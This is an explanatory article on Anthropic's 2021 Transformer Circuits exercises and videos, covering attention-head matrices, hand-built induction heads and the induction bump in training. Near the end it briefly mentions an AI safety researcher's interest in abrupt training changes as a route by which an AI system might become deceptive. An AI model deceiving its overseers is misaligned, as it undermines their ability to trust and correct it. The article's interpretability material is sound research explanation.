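# Chris Olah and the Transformer Circuits exercises and videos (2021)

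## What was released in 2021, and the ideas it assumes

In December 2021 the AI company Anthropic published a set of pencil-and-paper exercises and a playlist of informal videos about how transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, work inside. They came with a long technical paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which appeared on 22 December and describes a method for reverse engineering small language models. The method starts from the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and works back to the procedure they implement. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. Nelson Elhage, the paper's first author, likened it in a blog post to reverse engineering "a large unknown binary for which we lack source code". One can step through such a program and inspect every value in it and still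 not know what any of them are for.

The exercises supplement the paper. A reader gets a small behaviour, such as copying part of an earlier token's vector, and has to write down matrices that produce it. The authors explain in the preamble to the problem set, on the project's website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that such problems had helped them check that they understood transformers "all the way down to individual parameters" and were not "blurring over any confusions". According to *Transformer Circuit Videos*, on the same site, the team recorded the videos to share early thinking with colleagues at other institutions, and expected them to interest mainly people already trying to reverse engineer neural networks.

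Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, led the project and drafted the article. In their statement of contributions, Elhage and colleagues also credit Olah with the framework's foundational ideas and Neel Nanda with "major pedagogical improvements" to the draft. Several other colleagues tested ways of explaining the material. They don't say who wrote the problem set, and the only person they thank in connection with it is Tuomas Oikarinen, a reader who caught typos. "Olah's exercises" is therefore fair shorthand for exercises from a project Olah led, though he may not have written them.

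The care over teaching fits a view that Olah had defended in public for years. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that Olah mainly wrote and Shan Carter illustrated, argues that a field builds up debt when researchers publish ideas without working out how to explain them well. One person explains an idea and thousands have to understand it, so every reader has to do the work that the explainer skipped. Olah and Carter hold that refining an idea until others can grasp it "can take just as much effort and deep understanding as the initial discovery", and they complain that the people who do this get no credit for a real research contribution. They also say that researchers who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could, which is close to the rationale of the exercises.

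The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal that aimed to give explanations and interactive articles the standing of scientific publications. Its editors suspended the journal in July 2021. In the announcement, which Olah helped draft, they conceded that publication in a journal had done little to change how institutions regarded such work, and they recommended that most authors publish on their own websites (Distill, 2021). Olah's team began publishing on its own site five months later. On the project's home page, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team wrote that it would previously have submitted to Distill.

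### The parts of an attention-only transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. A leading space can change how a word is divided. " Ralph" with a space in front may be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". The model uses an embedding matrix, $W_E$, to turn each token into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the model's prediction of the next token.

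A model with no layers between the embedding and unembedding is the product $W_U W_E$. It can learn little more than which tokens often follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", because it has no attention heads to carry information from one position to another. The paper's example models have at most two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head, which makes the residual stream 768 numbers wide.

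A standard transformer also has an MLP layer after each attention layer, which is a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out because attention on its own allows an especially clean mathematical treatment, and because they had "had much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". Part of the difficulty is that each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so one cannot simply multiply the weights on either side of it together, as one can with the linear parts of an attention head. The authors call the omission a major weakness. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so one could understand less than the remaining third from attention alone. Elhage and colleagues also ignored biases and layer normalization (a rescaling of the stream before each layer),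 which they considered less important because one can fold most of both into the neighbouring weights.

Later researchers have made some progress in interpreting neurons by changing the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. The researchers then traced small, readable circuits for simple tasks. The sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable.

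### The opening questions

Seven short questions come before the numbered exercises in the problem set. The printed solutions start at Exercise 1, so a reader has to find the answers to these questions in the paper or work them out. The first question is about the high-level architecture, and the description above is enough to answer it. The second is to describe a single attention head in terms of four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ (called $W_{out}$ in the exercises).

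Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$, with $d_{model}$ entries, and let $d_{head}$ be the head's much smaller dimension. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each compress a stream vector to $d_{head}$ numbers, and $W_O$ expands $d_{head}$ numbers back to $d_{model}$. At position $i$, the head works as follows.

1. It forms a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, from the present position, and a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, from each position up to and including $i$.
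2. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total.
3. It forms a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, at each of those positions and takes the weighted average, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. It adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Since everything except the softmax is matrix multiplication, the steps collapse into two formulas:

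$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

Here $x$ without a subscript stands for all the stream vectors side by side, and the softmax runs only over the current and earlier positions. Real implementations also divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, but $W_Q$ can absorb this constant.

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as a whole, stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum, $\sum_h W_O^h r^h$, in which each head adds separately to the stream. Readers of the exercises can therefore design one head at a time. Trained models may not separate their computations by head, though. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), researchers decomposed a model's attention weights into simpler components and found none confined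 to a single head, which they took as weak evidence that some computations run across several.

**Which matrix reads, and which writes?** $W_V$ determines what the head picks up from the position it attends to, and $W_O$ determines where in the stream the result goes. Suppose the stream has only four dimensions, holding $(a, b, c, d)$, and the head has two. Let $W_V$ pick out the first two numbers and let $W_O$ put them in the last two places:

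$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O W_V \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ c \\ d \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

The values $c$ and $d$ at the earlier position don't affect what this head moves. If the head puts all its attention on one earlier token, the OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, fully describes what the head moves from that token to the present position.

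$W_Q$ and $W_K$ set a head's attention pattern, and only through their product $W_Q^T W_K$, the QK matrix. The QK matrix takes two residual stream vectors, one from the present position and one from a candidate source, and returns a single score. Where a head attends is thus separate from what it moves. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment: run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. Setting layer normalization aside, they note that the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

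This reduces four matrices to two, which is useful because different choices of the four can give exactly the same head. For example, rotating the queries and keys by the same amount leaves every dot product between them unchanged. The individual entries of a query or key vector therefore have no fixed meaning, and a reader whose answer to an exercise differs from the printed one may still be right. Running a model with the combined matrices would be wasteful. In a model with 64-dimensional heads and a 768-dimensional stream, a full OV matrix has 589,824 entries, while $W_O$ and $W_V$ together have 98,304.

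The products $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^T W_K$ each have rank at most $d_{head}$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. $W_V$ passes on only $d_{head}$ numbers, and $W_O$ cannot restore what $W_V$ has dropped. In the example above, the OV matrix is four by four and has rank two. The same reasoning applies to $W_Q^T W_K$, because queries and keys have only $d_{head}$ entries to compare. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) examined heads of 64 dimensions in GPT-2 and 128 in Mistral-7B, so a head in those models can use at most 64 or 128 directions of a much wider stream. Narrow heads also allow many of them to share one stream, because two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

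The last question concerns the product $W_V^2 W_O^1$, which can be used to tell whether a later head is reading an earlier head's output. The superscripts number the heads. Head 1 adds $W_O^1 r^1$ to the stream. When head 2, in a later layer, attends to that position and applies $W_V^2$, its value vector contains the term $W_V^2 W_O^1 r^1$. The small $d_{head} \times d_{head}$ matrix $W_V^2 W_O^1$ therefore maps the first head's result to its contribution to the second head's value vector. If this matrix is zero, head 2 moves nothing that head 1 wrote.

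Its singular values measure how much gets through. A singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into separate channels, each of which takes one input direction to one output direction and multiplies it by a factor, the singular value. Take the head above as head 1, which writes to the third and fourth places, and let head 2 read the first and third:

$$W_V^2 W_O^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

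The singular values are 1 and 0, so one of head 1's two dimensions reaches head 2 at full strength and the other does not reach it.

There is a catch in reading the sizes. Multiply $W_V^2$ by ten and divide $W_O^2$ by ten, and head 2 behaves exactly as before, yet the singular value has gone from 1 to 10. The number of nonzero singular values survives such rescaling, and their size doesn't. For the measurements in their paper Elhage and colleagues used the full OV matrices, which are immune to this, and divided the overall size of the product by the sizes of its two factors:

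$$\frac{\|W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^2\|_F \, \|W_{OV}^1\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. After publication, the researchers found that their software had reordered the matrices inside the norm to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for singular values. The corrected diagram still supported their main finding but showed more communication between heads than they had reported.

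A single score for a pair of heads may be too coarse in larger models. In *Talking Heads* (2024), researchers tested such scores on heads already known to interact, and the scores were not reliably higher than those for a random head. The connections stood out when the researchers split each head into its singular components and scored each component separately. For example, a head that detects repeated tokens communicated with certain later heads through two of its components far more than through any other. This result favours the problem set's question about singular values over the earlier paper's single score.

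An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries or keys as well as its values. The routes through the queries and keys, $W_Q^2 W_O^1$ and $W_K^2 W_O^1$, change which tokens the later head attends to. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows that once the earlier head has written to the stream, the later head's attention score splits into four terms: one without the earlier head's contribution, one with it in the key, one with it in the query and one with it in both. The route through the keys matters most in the small two-layer models of 2021, because Elhage and colleagues found that these models had learned induction heads that use it. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, so that the model predicts the same continuation again. It depends on another head in the previous layer, and most of the problem set consists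 of building such a pair by hand.

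## The exercises: writing attention heads by hand

Exercise 1 is a warm-up on how two heads combine. Exercises 2 and 3 each end with an induction head. In all three, the reader mostly fills matrices with zeros, ones and a few sines and cosines.

### Exercise 1: two heads that reach two tokens back

Small transformers often have several previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, but no head that attends two tokens back. In Exercise 1, the reader shows how two previous-token heads in successive layers can together act as such a head. The residual stream has 16 dimensions, numbered 0 to 15, and each head has four. Since both heads always attend to the previous token, the reader has to write only their value and output matrices.

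In part (a), head 1 has to copy dimensions 0–3 of the previous token into dimensions 8–11 of the present one. Writing $I_4$ for the four-by-four identity matrix, the answer is:

$$W_V^1 = \begin{pmatrix} I_4 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{out}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I_4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In part (b), head 2 has to copy three more dimensions of the previous token, plus one dimension that came from two tokens back. To get the last one, it must read a dimension that head 1 has written to. If head 2 reads dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 and writes them to 12–15, then $W_V^2$ has a 1 in each of columns 4, 5, 6 and 8, and $W_{out}^2$ has $I_4$ in its bottom four rows. The solutions on the Transformer Circuits Thread require only that one of the 1s in $W_V^2$ is in a column that head 1 writes to, and the other three are in columns that head 1 neither reads nor writes.

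Part (c) is to multiply out the two OV matrices, $W_{net} = W_{out} W_V$. Each is 16 by 16 with just four ones in it, so it is easier to list where the ones send things:

$$W_{net}^1:\ 0 \to 8,\ 1 \to 9,\ 2 \to 10,\ 3 \to 11 \qquad\quad W_{net}^2:\ 4 \to 12,\ 5 \to 13,\ 6 \to 14,\ 8 \to 15$$

For part (d) the reader combines them. After the first layer, the stream at position $i$ holds $x_i + W_{net}^1 x_{i-1}$. Head 2 reads the corresponding sum one position earlier, so the stream ends up as

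$$x_i + (W_{net}^1 + W_{net}^2)\,x_{i-1} + W_{net}^2 W_{net}^1\,x_{i-2}.$$

The product $W_{net}^2 W_{net}^1$ has a single 1, in row 15 and column 0, because $0 \to 8$ followed by $8 \to 15$ is the only path through both matrices. Suppose the token two back has a 5 in dimension 0. Head 1 copies that 5 to dimension 8 of the next token, and head 2 copies it from there to dimension 15 of the current token.

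The exercise ends with the claim that the two heads have used 7/8 of their capacity on one task and 1/8 on another. Together they can move eight numbers, of which seven are meant to come from one token back and one from two back. But the sum $W_{net}^1 + W_{net}^2$ has eight ones, not seven. The eighth, $8 \to 15$, copies whatever the previous token held in dimension 8 before head 1 wrote there. The fractions are right only if that value was zero, so that the entry moves nothing, but the problem set doesn't state this assumption. If the value wasn't zero, dimension 15 receives the sum of two numbers from two different tokens.

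Elhage and colleagues call such a combination a virtual attention head. It has its own OV matrix, $W_{net}^2 W_{net}^1$, and its own attention pattern, $A^2 A^1$, which is more spread out than the patterns it comes from. If each head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the present one, the virtual head puts 0.81 on the token two back, 0.18 on the previous one and 0.01 on the present one. Virtual heads are attractive because they are small and numerous. Two layers of 12 heads have 24 ordinary heads but 144 pairs, and a whole head is a lot of capacity for a task like checking whether the text is in the past tense. Virtual heads contributed little to the two-layer model in the paper, but Elhage and colleagues speculate that they matter more in large models.

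### Exercise 2: an induction head by pointer arithmetic

In programming, a pointer is the address of an item in memory, and adding one to it gives the address of the next item. Exercise 2 applies this idea to text. Many transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding, so the residual stream holds both the token's identity and its position. A head can copy the position vector like anything else in the stream, and another head can then use it as an address.

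Let $C$ be a matrix that reads the four largest components of a token's content from the residual stream, and $P$ one that reads the largest components of its position. In part (a), the head has to attend to tokens similar to the current one. Setting $W_Q = W_K = C$ achieves this, because the score is then the dot product of the two tokens' contents. The current token also matches itself perfectly, which causes a problem later.

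In part (b) the head has to attend to its own position, and the answer is $W_Q = W_K = P$. The position components come in cosine and sine pairs. At a frequency of $\alpha$ per token, position $n$ has the pair $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$, a point on a circle that moves by the angle $\alpha$ with each token. The dot product of the pairs for positions $i$ and $j$ is $\cos \alpha(i-j)$, which is largest when $i = j$.

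For part (c) the head has to attend to the previous position, and the hint is to think about a rotation matrix. Turning the circle back by $\alpha$ takes the vector for any position to the vector for the one before:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & \sin\alpha \\ -\sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R \begin{pmatrix} \cos \alpha n \\ \sin \alpha n \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \alpha (n-1) \\ \sin \alpha (n-1) \end{pmatrix}$$

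So $W_Q = RP$ and $W_K = P$, and the score becomes $\cos \alpha(i - 1 - j)$. With $\alpha = \pi/4$, the previous token scores 1, and the current token and the token two back each score 0.71. Sines and cosines are useful here because $R$ doesn't depend on $n$, so one fixed set of weights works at every position in the text.

A single frequency isn't enough, because at $\pi/4$ per token the rotation repeats every eight tokens, so the token nine back scores 1, the same as the previous token. Four-dimensional queries and keys have room for two frequencies. With a second frequency of $\pi/32$ at the same magnitude, the previous token scores 2, its two neighbours score 1.70, and the token nine back scores 1.71. This pair of frequencies still repeats every 64 tokens.

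A head can find the previous token without rotation. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing transformer weights by hand, also describes a version that stores each position's number $j$ and its square, and sets the score from position $i$ to $2(i-1)j - j^2$. At position 4, the scores for positions 1 to 4 are 5, 8, 9 and 8. The previous position always scores at least 1 higher than any other, however long the text. The drawback is that the stream has to hold large numbers, such as the square at position 2,048, which is over four million.

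Parts (d) to (f) build the induction head. For example, in the text "the cat sat the", the model should find the first "the" when it reaches the second, then move to the next token, "cat".

Head 1 has to find the earlier "the" without attending to the present one. In part (d) the reader therefore gives it eight-dimensional queries and keys, four for content and four for position, and makes the position part count against a match:

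$$\text{score} = (C x_i) \cdot (C x_j) - \beta\,(P x_i) \cdot (P x_j)$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the head avoids its own position. Part (e) adds the head's value and output matrices. $W_V$ reads the eight largest position components of the token the head attends to, and $W_{out}$ writes them into an unused part of the stream, along directions $v_0, v_1, \ldots$, so the second "the" now carries the position of the first.

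In part (f), head 2 reads that address into its query and rotates it as in part (c), but forwards. Its keys are the tokens' own positions. At $\pi/4$ per token, the first "the", at position 1, has the position vector $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating this vector forward by one token gives $(0, 1)$, the vector for position 2, where "cat" is. The scores below are for the second "the", with $\beta = 1$, one frequency, and a content match of 1 for the same word and 0 for a different one.

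| Position | Word | Content match | Position match | Head 1 score | Head 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 1 | −0.71 | **1.71** | 0.71 |
| 2 | cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 3 | sat | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | the | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The size of $\beta$ matters. At $\pi/4$ per token, the position term subtracts $0.71\beta$ from the score of the token one back and adds $\beta$ to the score of the token four back. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.59, an unrelated word four tokens back outscores a true match one token back. In "The cat sat the", the match is three tokens back, where a large $\beta$ helps.

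This is Q-composition, because head 1's output enters head 2's query. The product $W_Q^2 W_{out}^1$ is the forward rotation, whose singular values are all 1, so the whole address passes from head 1 to head 2's query. The corresponding key product, $W_K^2 W_{out}^1$, is zero.

### Exercise 3: an induction head from a previous-token head

Some transformers don't put position information into the residual stream. In rotary attention, for example, the model rotates queries and keys according to position, but not values, so $W_V$ has no position information to copy. These models need another algorithm, which the reader has to write in Exercise 3. That exercise has no lettered parts or hints, and the printed solutions stop after Exercise 2.

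One answer uses the pieces already built. Let $S$ be a matrix that reads four unused dimensions of the stream, so its transpose $S^T$ writes to them.

$$W_Q^1 = RP, \quad W_K^1 = P, \quad W_V^1 = C, \quad W_O^1 = S^T, \qquad W_Q^2 = C, \quad W_K^2 = S$$

Head 1 is the previous-token head from part (c) of Exercise 2. It copies each token's content into the spare dimensions of the next token. Head 2 uses the current token's content as its query and compares it with these copies. This is K-composition, because head 2's keys come from head 1's output. Here $W_K^2 W_O^1$ is the identity and $W_Q^2 W_O^1$ is zero, the reverse of Exercise 2.

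The trace needs one addition, a special token at the start of the text.

| Position | Word | Label from head 1 | Head 2 score at the last "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (start) | 0 |
| 1 | the | (start) | 0 |
| 2 | cat | the | **1** |
| 3 | sat | cat | 0 |
| 4 | the | sat | 0 |

Without the start token, the first "the" would have nothing before it. Attention weights must add up to one, so head 1 would attend to the word itself and label it "the", and head 2 would split its attention equally between "the" and "cat". The models that Elhage and colleagues trained had such a token, but the exercise doesn't mention it.

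The exercise may also mislead by saying that head 2 uses the labels "to construct queries and keys". In a model that reads from left to right, only the keys should come from the labels. If the queries did too, the query at the last "the" would use that token's label, "sat", and match no other token, because no other token follows "sat". The wording exactly fits masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. In these models, the position that needs a prediction holds a blank, so it has no content to use in a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that induction heads in six such models used a neighbouring token's label for both queries and keys. To fill the blank in "the cat sat the ___", the head matches the label "the" on the blank with the label "the" on "cat". The term combining the two labels added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score,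 and every other term stayed below 2.4.

### How the two algorithms compare

Both algorithms match once on content and once on position, in opposite orders. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) describe them step by step in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*. With K-composition, head 1 matches positions and moves content, and head 2 matches content. With Q-composition, head 1 matches content and moves a position, and head 2 matches positions. Ji-An and colleagues were interested in the Q-composition version because an established model of how people recall word lists can be rewritten in nearly the same form. In that model, a slowly changing context corresponds to position, and recalling a word brings back the context in which it appeared.

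The order matters when a word has already occurred more than once. In "the cat the dog the", the K-composition head finds two tokens labelled "the" and divides its attention between "cat" and "dog", which are both sensible predictions. In the pointer version, head 1 may divide its attention between the copies of "the" at positions 1 and 3. The average of their position vectors points in the direction of position 2, and shifting that by one leads to position 3, which is "the" again. The pointer version therefore works well only if head 1 attends to a single earlier copy.

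In the 2021 paper's models, Elhage and colleagues added position vectors just before the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so position never entered the residual stream. They note that this rules out pointer arithmetic. The problem set therefore leads the reader in six steps through an algorithm those models couldn't run, and covers the one they did learn in a single question without a solution. This is odd for a companion to that paper, though pointer arithmetic is probably the better exercise, since each part uses the one before.

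*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the Anthropic team's follow-up paper, reports evidence that the pointer version also occurs outside the exercises, in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its residual stream. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position, and the induction head rotates that position forward by one. The paper describes K-composition as the main way induction heads find their match and Q-composition as a lesser one.

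### What the reader does not have to write

Both induction exercises leave out the last step. The reader gets head 2 to attend to "cat" but doesn't write that head's value and output matrices, and without them the model can't use "cat" in its prediction. $W_V^2 = C$ would pick up the content of "cat", and $W_O^2$ would have to write it where the unembedding turns it into a high score for "cat". The content of the current word is still in the stream, so if the unembedding read both words from the same directions and with equal strength, "the" and "cat" would get the same score. To avoid this, the head has to write "cat" more strongly, or into directions that the unembedding reads and the embedding doesn't use.

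A later set of exercises on the blog Fruit of Preterition does go as far as the output. The reader writes the query, key, value and output matrices for a complete induction head, using labels such as "current token is A" instead of numbers. Trained heads copy less cleanly than hand-written ones. For one head in *Induction in Both Directions*, the copied token scored highest for only about a fifth of the vocabulary.

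In the exercises, the reader also has to put the highest score in the right place, but it can lead by any margin. Softmax never gives all the attention to one token, and when the gaps between scores are small, it doesn't come close. If head 2's scores from the pointer example go through a softmax unchanged, "cat" gets 35% of the attention even if the address is perfect. Multiplying the queries by 20 raises this to 99.4%. Yang and colleagues show that if the right token leads by at least $\gamma$ in a text of up to $N$ tokens, multiplying the queries by $\log(8N)/\gamma$ keeps the total error in the attention weights to at most a quarter, which is small enough to recover a stored 0 or 1 by rounding. For 2,048 tokens and a lead of 1, the factor is 9.7.

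The reader also doesn't have to decide what a head should do when it finds no match. In the pointer example, "sat" has no earlier copy, and with $\beta = 1$ head 1 scores "the" and "sat" itself equally. It copies a meaningless average of two positions, and head 2 follows it. In this situation, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the start token and have almost no effect. A hand-built head would need a similar default position to attend to.

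The exercises leave out MLP layers, which matters little because two attention layers are enough for induction. The larger omission is training, since writing the weights by hand shows that a transformer can implement the algorithm but gives no reason to expect that one would learn it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies whether one does, using a model of the same shape as the one in Exercise 3, with two attention-only layers of one head each. The researchers trained it on sequences of item–label pairs to predict the label of a final item. They describe the same circuit as in Exercise 3, in which the first layer copies each item onto the label after it and the second layer uses that copy to find the right label.

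## The videos: early research shown unfinished

The videos are much rougher than the exercises. On the playlist's page on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team calls them an experiment, compares them to talks on early results at a research group meeting, and warns that errors are "very possible". The paper has since superseded the first couple of videos. The page doesn't list titles, speakers or lengths, but Elhage and colleagues link to six of the videos from the paper's sections on similar content. One covers the theory of models with no attention layers, two cover one-layer models, and three cover two-layer models. Another video shows some interpretable neurons. In another, Catherine Olsson, who also worked on the paper, describes a sudden change early in training that the team called the induction bump.

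The paper is the closest written guide to the first six videos. There is also a machine transcript of *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, a lecture Olah gave to Stanford's CS25 course on transformers when the paper was still "a month or two out". Olah called the lecture the first public talk on the work.

### From bigrams to induction heads

The zero-layer video is about the product $W_U W_E$, which can store only bigram statistics (which tokens tend to follow which). Elhage and colleagues point out that this product is also a term in the equation for every larger transformer, where it covers the bigrams that the other parts miss. So $W_U$ shouldn't just undo $W_E$, despite being called the unembedding, because the model would then predict that every token repeats itself.

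For a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues multiply out the layers, so that the logits at position $i$ become a sum over separate paths:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ has a 1 for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The first term is the bigram path. In the second, $W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$ is a fixed table for each head that gives how attending to any token changes the score of every possible next token. A similar table built from the QK matrix gives how strongly each token attends to each other token. Together, the two tables describe a head as a list of skip-trigrams, three-token patterns in which the first token can be any distance back. For example, if "keep" occurs earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the score of "mind".

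This also explains some odd mistakes. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because it stores where to attend and what to predict in separate tables. Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs in the weights, though they didn't measure how much the bugs hurt the model's performance.

Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers needed a summary. They used eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions that it doesn't turn. A positive eigenvalue in the output table means, roughly, that a group of tokens raise one another's scores, which is a form of copying. By this measure 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were mostly copying, and reading the tables directly gave the same impression. It isn't proof, as a two-token table shows:

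$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, both positive, yet the first token lowers its own score by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and treat the measure as strong evidence, not proof. They also qualify the claim that they "fully understand" the one-layer model. They compare their understanding to that of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are too many numbers to hold in one's head.

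A two-layer model adds composition, and the researchers had to find out which of the new terms mattered. Each virtual head might be negligible, but together they could be important. To check, they ran the model several times with its attention patterns frozen. On the first of these runs, they saved the heads' outputs without adding them to the residual stream, which left only the bigram path. On the next, they added the saved outputs back, which brought in the individual heads but no chains of heads. The drop in loss between runs measures how much each kind of term contributes. Loss is the model's average prediction error, measured here in units of information called nats. In the lecture, Olah put the contribution of all the virtual heads in a two-layer model at 0.3 nats, small enough to set aside. Most of the improvement came from individual heads in the second layer.

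Several of those were induction heads. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, at the "D" of a later "Dursley", such a head attends to the token that followed "D" the first time. A familiar passage is weak evidence, because a head could have learned which tokens usually go together. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens, although statistics about language were useless there.

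Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, later tested how closely trained heads follow the algorithm in Exercise 3. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, he describes replacing the heads' attention scores with idealized ones. For the previous-token head, a perfect previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. Letting the head match on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The algorithm therefore describes the previous-token head well and the induction head less accurately.

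The paper's diagram of which heads feed into which was wrong when published because of the software error in the composition scores. The faulty formula happened to measure something close to what an induction head does with a previous-token head's output, so the diagram highlighted that connection and hid others. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This contradicts the statement, still in the paper, that only one first-layer head takes part in significant composition. Elhage and colleagues say that the bug affected one diagram, and their correction doesn't mention the videos. They found the bug after publication, so if the video on two-layer results shows the same plot, it is probably the faulty version.

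The neurons video covers a topic that the paper mostly avoids. Elhage and colleagues describe the interpretable neurons in the video as rare. One neuron the team discusses in the playlist responds to whether the next word should follow "an".

### The induction bump

As a language model trains, its loss usually falls along a smooth curve. Olah noticed a small bump in the curve of a two-layer model and suggested checking which tokens' predictions changed most during the bump. Olsson led the experiments that followed, presented them in a video of more than half an hour, and published them with colleagues in March 2022 as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

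The paper measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the gap is below 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it jumps to roughly 0.4, then stays there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The jump doesn't occur in one-layer models. In the larger models, which have up to 13 billion parameters, it happens entirely within the first 1–2% of training.

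Induction heads form in the same window, and the changes in individual predictions also look like the effect of these heads. In the Harry Potter paragraph, the model gets much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times it appeared earlier.

Two things that happen together needn't be cause and effect, so the researchers intervened. In some models they removed the need for a previous-token head by mixing each key with the one before it:

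$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In those without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

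The evidence for large models is much weaker. The researchers did no such removals in their full-scale models and had only 14 or 15 training snapshots of each, compared with 200 for the small ones. They concede that other kinds of composition might appear during the same period of training and contribute more in a large model. The result is still strong for small models, because changing the supposed cause also changed the effect.

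### Two viewers' responses

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, watched the whole playlist and recommended it in a post titled *Transformer Circuits*. Hubinger was most interested in the bump because it was the first case Hubinger knew of in which anyone had explained an abrupt change during training at the level of circuits. Many accounts of how an AI system might become deceptive depend on such a change. The bump is also easy to miss in the average loss, so Hubinger thought there might be others.

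It bothered Hubinger that, after the bump, large models gain no more from context than small ones do, although they plainly learn more interesting things from a prompt. Olsson's paper partly explains this. Large models are better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which a score that starts at token 50 misses. The researchers tried other starting points and still found little difference between models. They suggest that an equal gain is harder for a large model because it starts from a lower loss, but they still call the result strange. The score is probably a poor measure of what Hubinger had in mind, because it averages over all kinds of text, and learning a new task from a prompt is a small part of that.

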